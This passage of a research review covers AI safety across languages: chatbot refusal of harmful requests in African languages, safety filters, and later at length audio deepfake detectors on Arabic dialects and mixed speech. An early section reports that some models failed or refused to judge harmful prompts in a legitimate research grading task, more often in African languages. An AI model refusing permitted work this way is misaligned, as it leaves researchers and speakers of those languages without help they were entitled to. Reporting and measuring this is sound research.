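| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

This is the best evidence for the view that capable models remove most of the gap. Llama 3.1, a small and old model, had a safety score 44 points lower in African languages than in English, while GPT-5.6 Luna's was two points lower. The grader came from the same company as GPT-5.6 Luna and may have favoured it. But human reviewers in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba agreed with 87% to 96% of the grader's labels, and a gap of 44 points is too large for such bias to explain.

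The weaker models often gave incomplete, irrelevant or incoherent answers to harmful requests. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance" and did not count it as safe behaviour. A test that counts only harmful answers would treat it as safe, but a model that fails in this way can become more dangerous as its command of the language improves. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 harmful requests in Wolof, refuses 50, helps with 10 and answers the other 40 with nonsense. Such a test would rate it 90% safe. If the next version writes fluent Wolof, and refuses or helps with those 40 requests in the same proportion as the other 60, harmful answers would rise from 10 to about 17.

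This probably explains little of Grok's result in the Stanford study. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok had understood the prompts in Javanese, Swahili, Bengali and English, and correcting for comprehension failures changed its unsafe rates by less than a point. However, they didn't grade how well it wrote.

Azime and colleagues also found, while choosing their grader, that current safeguards treat languages unequally. They asked several models to assess harmful prompts and responses, which is a legitimate research task. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed or refused to judge 36% of the harmful prompts in African languages and 5% of those in English. Claude Fable 5 did the same with 11% of the harmless prompts in African languages and 3% of those in English. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never did so in African languages or English. A recent model may therefore block more legitimate requests in a low-resource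 language even if it gives no extra harmful help there.

### A small filter with local data

Separate filters did much worse than the best general models on the same prompts. In African languages, nearly half of the filters Azime and colleagues tested had an F1 of 0.53 or less at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. About half the prompts were harmful, so guessing would score around 0.50. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts, while the other filters mostly flagged harmless ones. A company that looked only at F1 couldn't tell which of these errors a filter made.

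Training on local examples reduced the need for a large model. Azime and colleagues trained a filter with 270 million parameters on their African-language prompts, the English versions and further English prompts about 40 African countries. It was competitive with ShieldGemma, a Google filter with 9 billion parameters. ShieldGemma was a weak baseline, with an average F1 of only 0.53 in the African languages, and the small filter had the advantage of training on prompts made in the same way as the test prompts. But a company or local platform with little money could run a model that small, and might not be able to afford a leading chatbot for every message.

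The result partly supports both sides of the argument. The small filter needed examples from African countries, but it also depended on shared representations, because it started from a version of XLM-R that Alabi and others had already adapted to African languages. How a team uses local data also matters. Training a small chatbot, AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, on harmful prompts paired with proper refusals and harmless ones paired with helpful answers raised its safety score in African languages from 50.5 to 73.9. When Azime and colleagues trained it to write a safety label and a category before each answer, the score fell to 38.5.

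### From languages to dialects

Transfer should be easier for Arabic dialects than for Wolof or Igbo, because the dialects share most of their vocabulary with Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), which has plenty of text. A model should represent a Moroccan threat made largely of MSA words much like its MSA equivalent. But shared vocabulary can also mislead a model. *Zamel* is a slur in Morocco and a style of singing in Yemen, and a model trained mostly on examples of one meaning will tend to apply that meaning in both dialects. A more capable model can use the surrounding words to work out where the writer comes from, but a comment of three or four words may not provide enough context.

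None of these four studies reports a score for an Arabic dialect. A more direct test would measure how chatbots answer harmful prompts in dialect. The studies also don't show whether transfer works for deepfake detectors. The closest evidence on whether better systems close the dialect gap comes from speech recognition, where the best system in EchoNova's comparison narrowed the gap between MSA and the dialects but didn't close it.

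## Whether deepfake detectors fail on the language or on the recording

If voice generators leave the same traces in every language, a deepfake detector that has learned those traces from English clips should also find them in Moroccan Arabic. But a detector trains only on clips labeled genuine or fake, so it may pick up any difference between the two groups. If all its examples are English, it may learn what genuine English sounds like and rate anything else as likely fake, including genuine Moroccan speech.

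Which data is worth paying for depends on why a detector fails. If it fails on unfamiliar languages, it needs genuine and fake recordings in each dialect. If the problem is unfamiliar microphones and generators, recordings from more devices and fakes from the latest generators would help, and the language of those recordings matters much less.

The evidence in 2024 suggested that detectors fail more on recordings and generators than on language. *Where are we in audio deepfake detection?* (2024), which introduced the SONAR test set, reported that large speech encoders tuned only on English data worked well across 38 languages. It concluded that realistic fakes were a bigger problem than fakes in other languages. Marek, Kawa and Syga, in *Are audio DeepFake detection models polyglots?*, first posted the same year, tested an English-trained detector built on XLS-R, a speech encoder pretrained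 on 128 languages. Its equal error rate (EER) was 1.6% on English and below 0.7% on French, Italian, Polish and Ukrainian, but 15.7% on Russian. They also found that a little data in the target language helped more than a larger amount from other languages, which suggests that language matters too. Both studies used fakes from generators that are now old.

### Distance between languages

*Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Um and Kim, 2026) makes the most direct recent case that detectors fail on the language. It uses the collection of genuine and fake speech that *SEA-Spoof* (2025) introduced, which covers Hindi, Tamil, Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Malay.

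Kim and colleagues first measured how far apart the languages sound. They ran every clip through a language identifier, a network that had learned to tell 107 languages apart and that turns a clip into a row of 256 numbers, *g*. Averaging *g* over all the clips in a language gives one row per language. The distance between languages A and B is then:

d(A, B) = 1 − (g_A · g_B) / (|g_A| |g_B|)

The distance is 0 when the two rows point in the same direction, and it grows as their directions diverge. EER tended to rise with the distance between the training and test languages for all six encoders in the study.

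They then tried to remove the language from the encoder's output. An encoder such as XLS-R turns the same clip into 2,048 numbers, *x*, some of which vary with the language. Kim and colleagues looked for a grid of weights, *W*, that predicts *x* from *g*. They chose the *W* that makes this quantity smallest:

‖X − GW‖² + λ‖W‖²

*X* and *G* stack up the *x* and *g* of every genuine training clip. The first term is the prediction error, and the second keeps the weights small so that *W* doesn't fit random noise. For any new clip, they subtracted the part of the encoder's output that the language numbers predict:

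x′ = x − gW

A simple classification layer then uses *x′* to label the clip. *W* is fitted only on genuine clips, so it cannot learn the traces of synthesis. The method also needs no recordings in the test language, because the identifier can produce a *g* for any clip.

Suppose one of the encoder's numbers rises by 0.1 when a clip is fake, but also rises with how strongly the speaker's accent resembles Hindi. A genuine clip with a strong accent might get 0.6, and a fake with a weaker accent might get 0.5, of which 0.4 comes from the accent. A detector that relied on this number would rank the genuine clip as more suspicious. If *W* correctly predicts 0.6 and 0.4 from the accents, subtracting those predictions leaves 0 for the genuine clip and 0.1 for the fake.

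With XLS-R as the encoder, the results were:

| Training languages | Test languages | EER before subtraction | EER after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | From the same region | 3.33% | 4.05% |
| One | Across mainland and maritime South-East Asia | 3.75% | 3.43% |
| One | Across South Asia and South-East Asia | 11.72% | 9.18% |
| Two from the same region | The other four | 10.82% | 6.44% |
| One mainland, one maritime | The other four | 9.67% | 5.30% |
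| One South Asian, one South-East Asian | The other four | 3.03% | 2.90% |

A detector trained on one language did over three times worse on distant languages than on related ones. Training on two distant languages gave much better results than training on two related ones, probably because no test language was then far from both. If dialects behave the same way, a developer with Egyptian recordings would gain more from adding Moroccan ones than from adding a dialect close to Egyptian. But Arabic dialects differ less from each other than Hindi and Thai do, so the gain might also be small.

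Subtraction helped most where the distance was greatest, as we would expect if detectors fail on the language. But it made XLS-R slightly worse on languages from the same region, so it may not help with closely related dialects.

The table may understate the problem for a company that uses one threshold for every language. The single-language results before subtraction average about 8% across all language pairs, but Kim and colleagues' overall figure for single-language training is 11.6%. The overall figure is most likely higher because it is calculated with one threshold for all five test languages, so a language whose clips all score high gets extra false alarms.

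### What else changed with the language

"Related" in these results means from the same region. Hindi and Tamil count as related although they belong to different language families, and so do Thai and Vietnamese. Moving from Thai or Vietnamese to Indonesian or Malay, or back, raised EER by less than half a point. EER rose noticeably only between South Asia and South-East Asia, where the recordings and the generators changed as well.

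*SEA-Spoof* used exactly the same generators for Indonesian and Vietnamese, but it used three of its ten open-source generators (Indic-TTS, Tacotron2 and FastPitch) only for Hindi and Tamil. It also took some of the genuine Hindi and Tamil speech from a collection of Indian recordings that it didn't use for the other four languages. A detector that was unaffected by language but did worse on new generators and new recording sources could therefore produce much the same table.

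This probably isn't the full explanation, because the material overlaps so much across languages. All six languages share six generators, including four commercial ones, and all take genuine speech from Common Voice, a public collection that volunteers record on their own devices. Repeating the experiment with only that shared material would separate the two explanations much better. *Bridging the SEA Gap* (June 2026) noted that the dataset was not publicly available, so few outsiders could do this.

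The subtraction step doesn't rule out the recording explanation either. A language identifier can also pick up the sound of a microphone or studio, especially when each language has its own recording sources. Subtracting what *g* predicts may then also remove some information about the recording conditions.

The original results from *SEA-Spoof* are just as hard to interpret. A detector trained on English collections had an EER of 1.25% on an English benchmark and 43.8% on the six Asian languages. The paper presents this as a failure to cross languages, but the generators had changed too. On fakes from commercial systems, the same detector's EER ranged from 48.5% (Vietnamese) to 68.6% (Tamil) across languages, and from 44.4% (HeyGen) to 67.3% (an OpenAI voice model) across generators, so it varied about as much with the generator as with the language. An EER above 50% means the detector ranked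 clips worse than guessing would, and tended to score genuine clips as more fake than the fakes.

Extra training on the Asian data cut the overall EER to 0.2%, but the test clips came from the same recording sources and generators as the new training clips. The result shows that the detector could learn this collection, but not whether it would work on other recordings, such as a Tamil speaker's phone call.

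### Keeping the generators the same

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *SpeechFake*, came closer to isolating language. They trained detectors on English and Chinese and tested them on 46 languages, with all the genuine speech from Common Voice and no generator that was missing from training. One detector, AASIST, works directly on the sound wave. The other feeds AASIST with the output of XLS-R. The table gives their EERs after 20 and 50 passes through the training data:

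| Test language | AASIST, 20 passes | AASIST, 50 passes | With XLS-R, 20 passes | With XLS-R, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (in training) | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Chinese (in training) | 2.1% | 3.5% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Spanish | 14.6% | 3.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| French | 22.5% | 9.7% | 12.1% | 0.4% |
| Hindi | 26.1% | 20.3% | 11.9% | 1.0% |
| Persian | 9.7% | 8.6% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| 37 others combined | 6.0% | 4.9% | 4.6% | 0.2% |

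Language clearly affected the detector without a pretrained encoder, which still had an equal error rate of 20% on Hindi at the end of the experiment. With the pretrained encoder XLS-R and enough training, the gap between languages almost disappeared. Huang and colleagues credit the encoder's earlier exposure to many languages. Their result is the best evidence for the view that transfer can solve the problem.

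Changing the type of generator raised error rates more. When Huang and colleagues trained the XLS-R detector only on text-to-speech fakes in English and Chinese, its EER was 1.0% on other fakes of that kind. It rose to 9.8% on voice conversion, which gives existing speech a new voice, and to 14.3% on vocoder fakes, which rebuild a recording from a compressed description of its sound. But the EER was only 0.2% on commercial text-to-speech systems that were also new to the detector.

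Every genuine clip came from Common Voice, so a detector could also have achieved near-perfect scores in all 46 languages by learning what a Common Voice recording sounds like. The mix of generators also varied by language, because only one of the six tools covered every language. Huang and colleagues warn against reading too much into language labels. On one older English benchmark, a detector trained on their Chinese data had an EER of 1.0%, compared with 5.3% for one trained on their English data.

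In *HQ-MPSD*, Li, Alber and colleagues (2025) controlled more than that and got nearly the opposite result. They took audiobook recordings in eight European languages, cloned each reader's voice and spliced a few synthetic words into the genuine recording. The generator, splicing method, added background noise and type of recording were the same in every language. A detector that used XLS-R and was trained on the English clips had an EER of 0.6% in English and between 41% and 44% in the seven other languages. This is strong evidence that language alone can make a detector fail.

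The results don't support the idea that detectors do worse on languages more distant from English, however. German and Dutch are English's closest relatives in the set, but the XLS-R detector's EER was 42% on both, compared with 44% on Polish. A detector using a much cruder summary of the sound spectrum was less accurate in English, with an EER of 4.3%, but did better than the XLS-R detector in every other language, with EERs from 22% to 31%. Li and colleagues suggest that XLS-R lost its ability to generalize across languages when they tuned it on English alone. Huang and colleagues trained on two very different languages, and Kim and colleagues left the encoder unchanged, which may be why XLS-R transferred better for them. Spotting a few fake words is also harder than spotting a clip that is fake throughout.

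Li and colleagues' other experiment weakens the language explanation further. They tested two detectors trained on an older English collection of partial fakes on the new English clips. The detectors' EERs were 51% and 57%, worse than any XLS-R result across languages. The older fakes had audible joins between the real and synthetic parts, and the detectors had apparently learned to find those joins.

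### Sixty-six languages without genuine speech

In *When Spoof Detectors Travel*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) tested far more languages, though not Arabic. They produced 2,732 hours of fake speech in 66 languages with 24 open-source generators and ran 11 public detectors on it. They set each detector's threshold on existing benchmarks, then measured the share of the new fakes the detector caught.

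Detection rates varied widely between languages even when the same generator made the fakes. On fakes from a generator called Piper, the detector AASIST3 caught nearly all the Danish clips and fewer than 1% of the Welsh ones, while another detector, Nes2Net, caught 0.1% of the Danish and 97% of the Welsh. Borodin and colleagues take such differences as direct evidence that language has an effect of its own.

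That conclusion goes too far, because the study used each generator's default voice for each language. Switching from Danish to Welsh therefore also changed the speaker, and probably the recordings used to make the voice. Which of the two languages was harder also depended on the detector, so neither is harder in general. About 45 of the 66 languages had only one generator, which makes it difficult to tell whether the language or the voice caused the errors.

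Ten of the 11 detectors caught a slightly larger share of fakes in the 45 low-resource languages than across all 66 languages, although the paper's text says that several did noticeably worse. AASIST3, for example, caught 93% in the low-resource languages and 90% overall.

Catching more fakes in unfamiliar languages doesn't necessarily mean that the detectors work. A detector that treats unfamiliar speech as suspicious would catch more fakes, but it would also flag more genuine speakers. Borodin and colleagues had no genuine speech in their collection, so they couldn't measure false positives. AASIST3 already flagged about 41% of the genuine clips in the benchmarks they used to set its threshold, which makes its high catch rate much less reassuring.

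Training on a collection like this would be worse than testing on it. Ciobanu, Hiji and colleagues warn in *XMAD-Bench* (2025) that a detector can mislabel speech in a language when its training data lacks either genuine or fake examples in that language. Suppose the training data has genuine and fake English clips but only fake Moroccan ones. A detector that learned to label all Moroccan speech as fake would be right every time in training, but in use it would flag every Moroccan speaker. ArFake, the Arabic collection described earlier, avoids this by including both genuine and fake speech in each dialect.

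### New recordings and new generators

The best evidence against the language explanation is that detectors can fail badly even when the language stays the same. Ciobanu and colleagues trained detectors separately in seven languages, including Arabic, and gave each detector two tests. The first used new speakers from the same recording source and fakes from the same generators. The second used a different source and different generators. In the second Arabic test, the genuine speech came from YouTube instead of Common Voice, and the fakes came from a generator not used in training. Half the clips were fake, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

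| Detector | Arabic, same source and generators, accuracy | Arabic, new source and generator, accuracy | Arabic, new source and generator, EER | English, new source and generators, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 100.0% | 37.8% | 57.3% | 47.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 100.0% | 25.1% | 68.5% | 54.0% |
| SepTr | 96.8% | 36.2% | 60.6% | 42.3% |
| AST | 100.0% | 73.4% | 26.7% | 69.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 100.0% | 75.0% | 25.8% | 69.7% |
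| Whisper encoder | 100.0% | 53.2% | 37.7% | 90.9% |

ResNet-50 went from a perfect score on Arabic clips to getting three in four Arabic clips wrong. The detectors weren't consistently worse in Arabic than in English. The one based on Whisper was far worse, but AST and wav2vec 2.0 were slightly better.

Changing only the language reduced accuracy relatively little. Ciobanu and colleagues also trained the detectors on Arabic, German, Romanian, Russian and Spanish and tested them on English and Mandarin. On clips from the same type of source as the training data, five of the six detectors were at least 98.5% accurate. When the source and generators changed as well, accuracy fell to between 73% and 89%.

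We can't tell from these tests whether the new microphones, speakers or generators lowered performance, because all three changed at once. Dialect may have changed too, since Common Voice volunteers read sentences aloud, while people on YouTube often talk in dialect. Part of the fall in performance on Arabic could therefore be a dialect effect that the dataset doesn't record. The differences between languages are just as hard to interpret, because few generators cover all seven languages and Ciobanu and colleagues had to use different ones for each.

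A detector can have a low EER even when its scores have shifted. On the new Romanian clips, the Whisper detector had an EER of 2.2% but was only 76% accurate, because the old threshold no longer suited its scores. A company could easily fix this by setting a new threshold, but only if it had enough labelled Romanian clips to notice the shift.

For *BabelFake*, Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026) avoided many of these problems by collecting their own recordings. They recruited 496 speakers of English, German, Italian, French or Spanish, had them all follow the same webcam procedure at home, and produced fakes with 11 video methods and four voice generators. They scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random genuine clip. Guessing would score 50%.

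No language was consistently harder. The best detector's scores ranged from 77.5% on Italian to 83.8% on Spanish. Another detector did best on English (78.7%) after training on one collection and on Italian (77.4%) after training on a different one, so which language was easiest depended on the training data.

The result provides little evidence about Arabic dialects. All five languages are European and have plenty of data, and Segna and colleagues name Arabic among the languages they still need to cover. Most of the detectors also used video of the speaker's face. The two that used only sound scored between 42% and 64%, partly because many of the fakes had altered video and genuine audio. Detectors this close to guessing in every language provide little evidence about differences between languages.

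### A test that varies only the dialect

None of these collections varies only the language. Borodin and colleagues say that a valid benchmark would need genuine recordings that match in speaker, text and recording channel. Such recordings are difficult to collect for Danish and Welsh because few people speak both. They are much easier to collect in a diglossic community, where the same person can read a sentence in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and then say it in dialect, into the same phone in the same room.

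Fakes are harder to match, since a voice generator trained mostly on Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) may produce clumsy Yemeni, and a detector could then catch the Yemeni fakes because they are bad. Vocoder fakes can avoid this problem because a vocoder rebuilds an existing recording instead of generating speech from text. Researchers could pass each speaker's MSA and dialect clips through the same vocoder, and test text-to-speech fakes separately.

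After training a detector on MSA, they could then change one thing at a time:

| Test clips | If language is the problem | If recordings and generators are the problem |
|---|---|---|
| MSA, same microphones and generators | Few errors | Few errors |
| Dialect, same microphones and generators | Many errors | Few errors |
| MSA, new microphones or generators | Few errors | Many errors |
| Dialect, new microphones or generators | Many errors | Many errors |

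Tests like those in the second and third rows would show whether detectors fail on the language or on the recording. Most tests of detectors on "new languages" resemble the last row, where both explanations predict failure. If the errors in the last row far exceeded those in the second and third rows added together, the language and recording problems would be making each other worse, as Borodin and colleagues suspect.

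Researchers would need to report false positives at a fixed threshold as well as EER, or they could miss a shift like the one in Romanian. They would also need many speakers. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between false positive rates of 5% and 10% requires roughly 430 independent genuine clips in each variety. Forty clips from each of 11 speakers would not be independent, because a detector that wrongly flags one of a person's clips will probably flag most of the others.

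## How deepfake detectors do on Arabic dialects and mixed speech

Researchers have tested deepfake detectors on Arabic dialects in three large collections, ArFake, ArA-DF 2026 and ArEnAV. None of these varies only the dialect, so no one has isolated how many errors dialect causes. In their tests, changing the voice generator or adding noise to the training clips usually made more difference than dialect did.

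### Eight dialects and four voice generators

Elsetohy and colleagues built ArFake from Casablanca, the corpus of television speech in eight dialects. They used four voice generators to produce fake versions of the sentences in the genuine clips, then trained separate detectors on each generator's output to see which generator's fakes were hardest to detect. Twelve native speakers also rated the realism of eight fakes from each generator, one per dialect.

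| Voice generator | EER, detector using Whisper's encoder | EER, support vector machine | Realism, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FishSpeech | 6.92% | 14.58% | 3.72 |
| XTTS-v2 | 1.73% | 3.82% | 2.99 |
| ArTST | 0.28% | 0.00% | 1.93 |
| VITS | 1.14% | 0.00% | 1.70 |

A support vector machine, a decades-old type of classifier, separated the ArTST and VITS fakes from genuine speech without error, using only a crude summary of the sound spectrum. Elsetohy and colleagues suspected that these generators leave obvious artifacts, and the listeners' low ratings suggest they were right.

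The detectors in the main test were trained on fakes from FishSpeech, XTTS-v2 and ArTST together. The best one had an equal error rate (EER) of 4.88% and an accuracy of 96.86%. But about 82% of the test clips were fake, so a detector that labelled every clip fake would have been about 82% accurate. The test also had twice as many ArTST fakes, which were easy to detect, as the harder FishSpeech ones.

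The best detector caught 98.3% of the fakes made by VITS, a generator held out of training to test how detectors coped with an unfamiliar one. This was an easy test, because VITS was the least realistic of the four generators. The VITS set also contained no genuine speech, so a detector that called every clip fake would have scored 100%.

Elsetohy and colleagues tested the detector on each of eight dialects after training it on the other seven. Accuracy ranged from 88.45% on Palestinian to 93.51% on a dialect labeled MR. They call this dialect Moroccan, but it is probably Mauritanian, because MR is Mauritania's country code and their table of listeners' ratings has a separate column for MA, Morocco's code.

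These scores are three to eight points below the 96.86% on the combined test, but the gap may not be due to dialect alone. Each dialect in Casablanca comes from different television series, so leaving out a dialect also leaves out its actors, microphones and soundtracks. For the combined test, Elsetohy and colleagues split the data by percentage of clips, not by speaker, so many of the test voices were probably also in the training data.

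The ranking of the dialects by difficulty doesn't fit a dialect explanation either. Palestinian was the hardest for the detector, even though it is close to Jordanian, which was in the training data. Mauritanian was apparently the easiest, although Whisper made more errors on it than on any other dialect in the Casablanca dataset.

The detector may also have learned differences in sound quality. When Elsetohy and colleagues ran Whisper on the clips, its word error rate was 94% on the genuine speech but only 63% on the XTTS-v2 fakes and 66% on the ArTST ones. Those generators apparently produced clearer or more standard speech than the television originals. A detector could rely on that difference without learning much about synthesis, and it would then tend to mistake genuine speech recorded on a good microphone for a fake.

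### Adding noise to the training clips

ArabicSpeech's *ArA-DF 2026* (2026) was a competition with one track for dialects and another for noisy or distorted recordings. The organisers, from the Saudi company HUMAIN and the German research centre DFKI, supplied 22,500 labelled training clips and 21,000 more for development. The final tests had 144,210 clips on the dialect track and 127,746 on the other. About three-quarters of the clips in each test were fake.

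The organisers' baseline detector, published as ArabicSpeech's *ArA-DF-Baseline*, passes the output of the XLS-R encoder to AASIST. Its EER was 14.54% on the dialect track and 27.11% on the acoustic track, so it made more errors on recordings that were hard to hear than on unfamiliar dialects.

Most of this error was avoidable. *UZH-CL at ArA-DF 2026* (Farhadipour, Vukovic and Motlicek, 2026) describes an entry from Zurich that reached an error rate of 1.96% on the dialect track and 1.04% on the acoustic track. It placed sixth of 14 teams on dialects and third of 12 on acoustics.

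Most of the Zurich detectors use W2V-BERT 2.0, a pretrained speech encoder with 24 layers. In the core version, the team left the encoder's weights unchanged and added ten trainable vectors to the input of every layer. Training adjusted only those vectors and the small layers that combine the encoder's output into a score, together less than 1% of the parameters. Tuning a whole encoder on a small dataset can overwrite what it learned in pretraining, which Li and colleagues suspected had happened to their XLS-R detector.

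The team also added artificial noise and distortion to the training clips. Suppose most genuine training clips have a faint hiss from cheap microphones and most fakes don't. A detector can then do well in training by treating hiss as a sign of genuine speech, but it will flag a real person's recording from a quiet studio as fake. If developers add hiss at random to both kinds of clip, hiss no longer helps tell them apart, and the detector has to learn other differences.

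The table compares detectors with the same encoder and the same method of adapting it:

| Training clips | Added in training | EER, dialect track | EER, acoustic track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22,500 from the competition | No noise or distortion | 9.34% | 17.32% |
| 22,500 from the competition | Distortion | 3.06–3.15% | 1.76–1.98% |
| 22,500 from the competition | Distortion, background noise and echo | 3.01% | 1.83% |
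| About 100,000 Arabic | Distortion, background noise and echo | 3.31–3.53% | 1.58–2.68% |
| About 264,000 multilingual | Distortion, background noise and echo | 3.56% | 2.08% |

Distorting the training clips cut the error on the dialect track by about two-thirds without adding any dialect clips. The team also partly retrained two versions of the encoder on the 100,000 Arabic clips. The version trained with only speed changes had an equal error rate (EER) of 6.53% on the dialect track, and the version trained with noise and distortion had 3.37%.

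Single detectors did not improve further on the dialect track with more training data. Adding the organisers' development clips nearly doubled the official training data but worsened the result to 4.66%. On the acoustic track, the best detector trained on the larger collections reached 1.39%, a small improvement. Each figure comes from one training run, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

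Larger collections did help when the team combined detectors. Six detectors together had an EER of 2.16% on the dialect track, and adding three trained on the multilingual collection reduced it to 1.96%. Detectors trained on different material tend to make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when their scores are averaged. The team couldn't check whether the outside collections shared speakers or recordings with the test, so some of this gain may not carry over to new material.

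The large gain from added noise suggests that the dialect track also changes the recordings or the generators. Noise should not have helped so much if the main problem were a shortage of dialect clips. ArabicSpeech designed the evaluation to reward detectors that work beyond a narrow set of speakers, synthesis systems and recording conditions, and it didn't limit this aim to the acoustic track.

Noise doesn't fully explain the errors on dialects. Farhadipour and colleagues also built detectors on two general audio encoders, Dasheng and the one from Qwen3-Omni, and trained both with added noise. The detectors' EERs were 3.60% and 3.03% on the acoustic track, but 12.10% and 8.88% on the dialect track. The team suggests that these encoders preserve details of the recording better than details of the dialect. Unfamiliar generators could produce the same pattern, and the two explanations can't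 be separated because the team reports only one error rate for all dialects together.

### Videos with a few changed words

People who speak Arabic often mix in English, and a forger can take advantage of that by changing a single word. Kuckreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me Habibi, Is It Real or Fake?*, created ArEnAV, a collection of 387,072 short videos, to test detectors on such changes. They made the fakes in four steps:

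1. They cut 8,809 YouTube videos into clips and transcribed the speech with a version of Whisper tuned on Arabic and English.
2. GPT-4.1-mini changed the meaning of each sentence, usually by replacing one to three words. The new word could stay in the same variety, switch between Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and a dialect, or switch to English. In one clip, "I thank all the present sponsors" became "I hate all the present sponsors", with "sponsors" in English both times.
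3. A voice-cloning program spoke the new sentence in the original speaker's voice. The team discarded it unless Whisper transcribed it exactly as intended, then spliced the changed part into the original recording.
4. A lip-sync program redrew the speaker's mouth to match.

Some of the fakes alter only the sound and others only the pictures. The altered part lasts 0.7 seconds on average. About a quarter of the videos mix Arabic and English. The Arabic includes MSA, Egyptian, Levantine and Gulf speech but no Maghrebi dialect.

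Kuckreja and colleagues tested detectors before and after training them on ArEnAV. They scored them by AUC, for which guessing gives 50%:

| Detector | All videos, before | All videos, after | Without picture-only fakes, before | Without picture-only fakes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLSR-Mamba (sound only) | 39.2% | 73.0% | 52.5% | 86.3% |
| BA-TFD (sound and picture) | 61.7% | 75.9% | 59.4% | 72.2% |
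| BA-TFD+ (sound and picture) | 61.0% | 80.0% | 59.4% | 72.9% |

Before it was trained on ArEnAV, XLSR-Mamba performed close to chance on it, even when every fake had altered audio. But the model had been trained on an older English collection in which the synthetic speech usually filled the whole clip. ArEnAV differs from that collection in language, generators and length of the fake speech, so language may not be the only cause of the poor result.

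Detectors that analyze only the images also did badly. Kuckreja and colleagues tested six that were trained on FaceForensics++, an older collection of face videos. Five had scores on that collection, ranging from 93% to almost 100%, but all six scored between 49% and 56% on ArEnAV. These detectors don't use audio, so language switching can't explain most of their failure. Likely causes are the new lip-sync programs, the short fakes, and the artificial camera faults that the team added to both genuine and fake videos.

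Finding the fake part within a video was harder still. BA-TFD+ scored 44.4% out of 100% for locating fakes on AV-Deepfake1M, which changed words in a similar way. On ArEnAV it scored 3.7%, even after training on that collection. Kuckreja and colleagues point out that ArEnAV's fake segments are about twice as long as those in AV-Deepfake1M, so shorter fakes can't explain the drop. They attribute it to the difficulty of mixed and multilingual speech, but the collections also differ in their generators and added camera faults.

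People found the fakes difficult too. Nineteen volunteers, 15 of them native Arabic speakers, judged 20 videos and were right 60% of the time. When the changed word was English, 85% of them missed it. Kuckreja and colleagues suggest that the programs clone English better than Arabic, and that listeners expect a speaker's tone to change when the speaker switches languages. Twenty videos are too few to confirm this, but if they are right, fakes are somewhat harder for people to notice in mixed speech.

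### Whether switching languages fools detectors

Kuckreja and colleagues report that XLSR-Mamba did worst on mixed speech, but they give no separate scores for mixed and Arabic-only clips. They also show four genuine videos that BA-TFD+ flagged as fake at the moment the speaker switched languages, and write that the detector frequently makes this mistake.

The mistake was probably infrequent, judging by the paper's own figures. BA-TFD+ was only 27% accurate at the threshold used, on a test in which 75% of the videos were fake. A detector that labelled everything genuine would have been 25% accurate. Unless BA-TFD+ did worse than guessing at that threshold, it labelled nearly everything genuine and flagged no more than about 5% of the genuine videos as fake. The four examples show that switching can coincide with a false alarm, but not how often it causes one.

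The voice generator made a far larger measured difference. XLSR-Mamba's accuracy after training ranged from 19.4% on one voice-cloning method to 95.8% on another. The team used the most easily detected method only for sentences entirely in Arabic, so Arabic-only fakes would look somewhat easier to catch even if switching languages had no effect.

*Detecting deepfakes in the presence of code-switching*, an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where most of the team works, states that switching significantly reduced detectors' performance, but the published results don't establish that. In their conference slides, Kuckreja and colleagues say that ArEnAV makes a controlled study of language mixing possible. Such a study could make two copies of one Arabic sentence, replace the same word with a different Arabic word in one and an English word in the other, and use the same voice generator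 for both.

*VietPrism* (Hoang and Le, 2026), a Vietnamese collection, comes closer to this. It contains 993 hours of genuine speech from YouTube, nearly half of it in clips that mix Vietnamese and English. The fakes come from four voice generators, and each is paired with a genuine clip of the same speaker saying the same words, so a detector can't tell them apart by the words or the speaker.

Fakes that switched languages were harder to detect than unmixed ones for only one of the four generators, a commercial system called MiniMax. For one detector, the EER on MiniMax fakes was up to 7.1 percentage points higher with switching. Hoang and Le suggest that MiniMax blends sounds more smoothly where the language changes. But the mixed and unmixed sentences came from different moments of speech, and perhaps from different speakers, so switching may not account for the whole increase.

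Hoang and Le also compared regional dialects. They tested five detectors that had already trained on some Vietnamese but not on this collection:

| Detector | South | North | Central | Southwest | Overseas | Easiest generator | Hardest generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADF-XLS-R-2B | 13.7% | 14.4% | 13.1% | 14.4% | 13.4% | 0.0% | 56.3% |
| DFA-1B | 16.6% | 18.3% | 17.5% | 28.7% | 26.9% | 11.0% | 34.3% |
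| DFA-500M | 21.0% | 21.7% | 22.3% | 33.2% | 28.3% | 15.1% | 38.5% |
| ADF-W2V2-L | 31.2% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 35.5% | 14.2% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| ADF-MMS-300M | 52.3% | 50.4% | 49.7% | 50.5% | 48.8% | 1.4% | 100.0% |

Every detector's equal error rate (EER) varied more between generators than between dialects. The two DFA detectors had EERs about 12 points higher on southwestern speech than on southern speech, while ADF-XLS-R-2B showed little difference. Speech from Vietnamese people living overseas was harder for the DFA detectors and much easier for ADF-W2V2-L. Central speech makes up only 2% of the collection, but it was about as easy as the two largest dialects for all five detectors.

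The collection has only 30 southwestern speakers and 39 from overseas, so a few unusual voices or poor recordings could explain some of these differences. A real difference of 12 points would still matter to the people affected, even if a new generator can worsen detection more.

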